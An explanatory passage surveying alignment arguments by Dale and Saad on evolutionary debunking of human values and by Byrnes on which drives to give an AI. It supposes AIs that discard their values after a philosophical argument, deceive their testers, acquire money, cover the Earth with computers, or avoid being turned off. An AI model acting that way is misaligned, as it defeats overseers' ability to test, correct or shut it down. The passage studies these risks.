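Dale and Saad raise the deeper worry that evolution may have given people values for reasons unrelated to whether those values are right. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. If people favour their own group because this helped their ancestors cooperate,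 the strength of the feeling isn't evidence that the group deserves favour. Copying the drive into an AI would copy the bias, and the AI might count other AIs as its group.

Arguments that evolution discredits human values are very controversial. The most ambitious ones prove too much, because if evolution discredited every human value, designers would have no basis for choosing any goal for an AI, including the goal of correcting human errors. Some philosophers reply that moral truths depend on human attitudes, as rules of etiquette do, so the evolutionary origin of those attitudes doesn't discredit them. Narrower arguments, which target only some values, are more plausible because people can still use their other values to judge the suspect ones.

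Even an unsound debunking argument could cause trouble if an AI accepted it. Dale and Saad imagine developers who train an AI to give up prejudices against other species once it learns that those prejudices come from tribal instincts. The AI might then also discard the belief that friends and family matter, because that belief has tribal roots too. This would be goal misgeneralisation triggered by a philosophical argument. Hiding such arguments probably wouldn't work for long, since a capable AI could find them online or work them out. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views influence the AI's decisions, so that one argument is less likely to overturn all the AI's values.

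Designers could avoid much of this by giving an AI very few human drives. An AI that designs solar cells doesn't need to want friends or admiration. Byrnes thinks it may need curiosity while it is learning, but he would turn that off later, because an AI that was curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. By the time its curiosity is turned off, the AI should be able to recognize when learning something would be useful. Nobody knows how long designers can safely wait before turning it off, and trial and error would be dangerous with an AI that might deceive its testers.

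Leaving out social drives would also remove a restraint on harmful behavior. A novelist may badly want to finish a book and still refuse to steal to pay the rent. An AI that cared only about future solar cells would have no such scruple, and it would have reasons to acquire money and avoid being turned off. Byrnes therefore thinks that even an AI with a narrow purpose must want people to stay informed, in control and able to turn it off. He thinks designers who got this motivation right could recover from getting others somewhat wrong.
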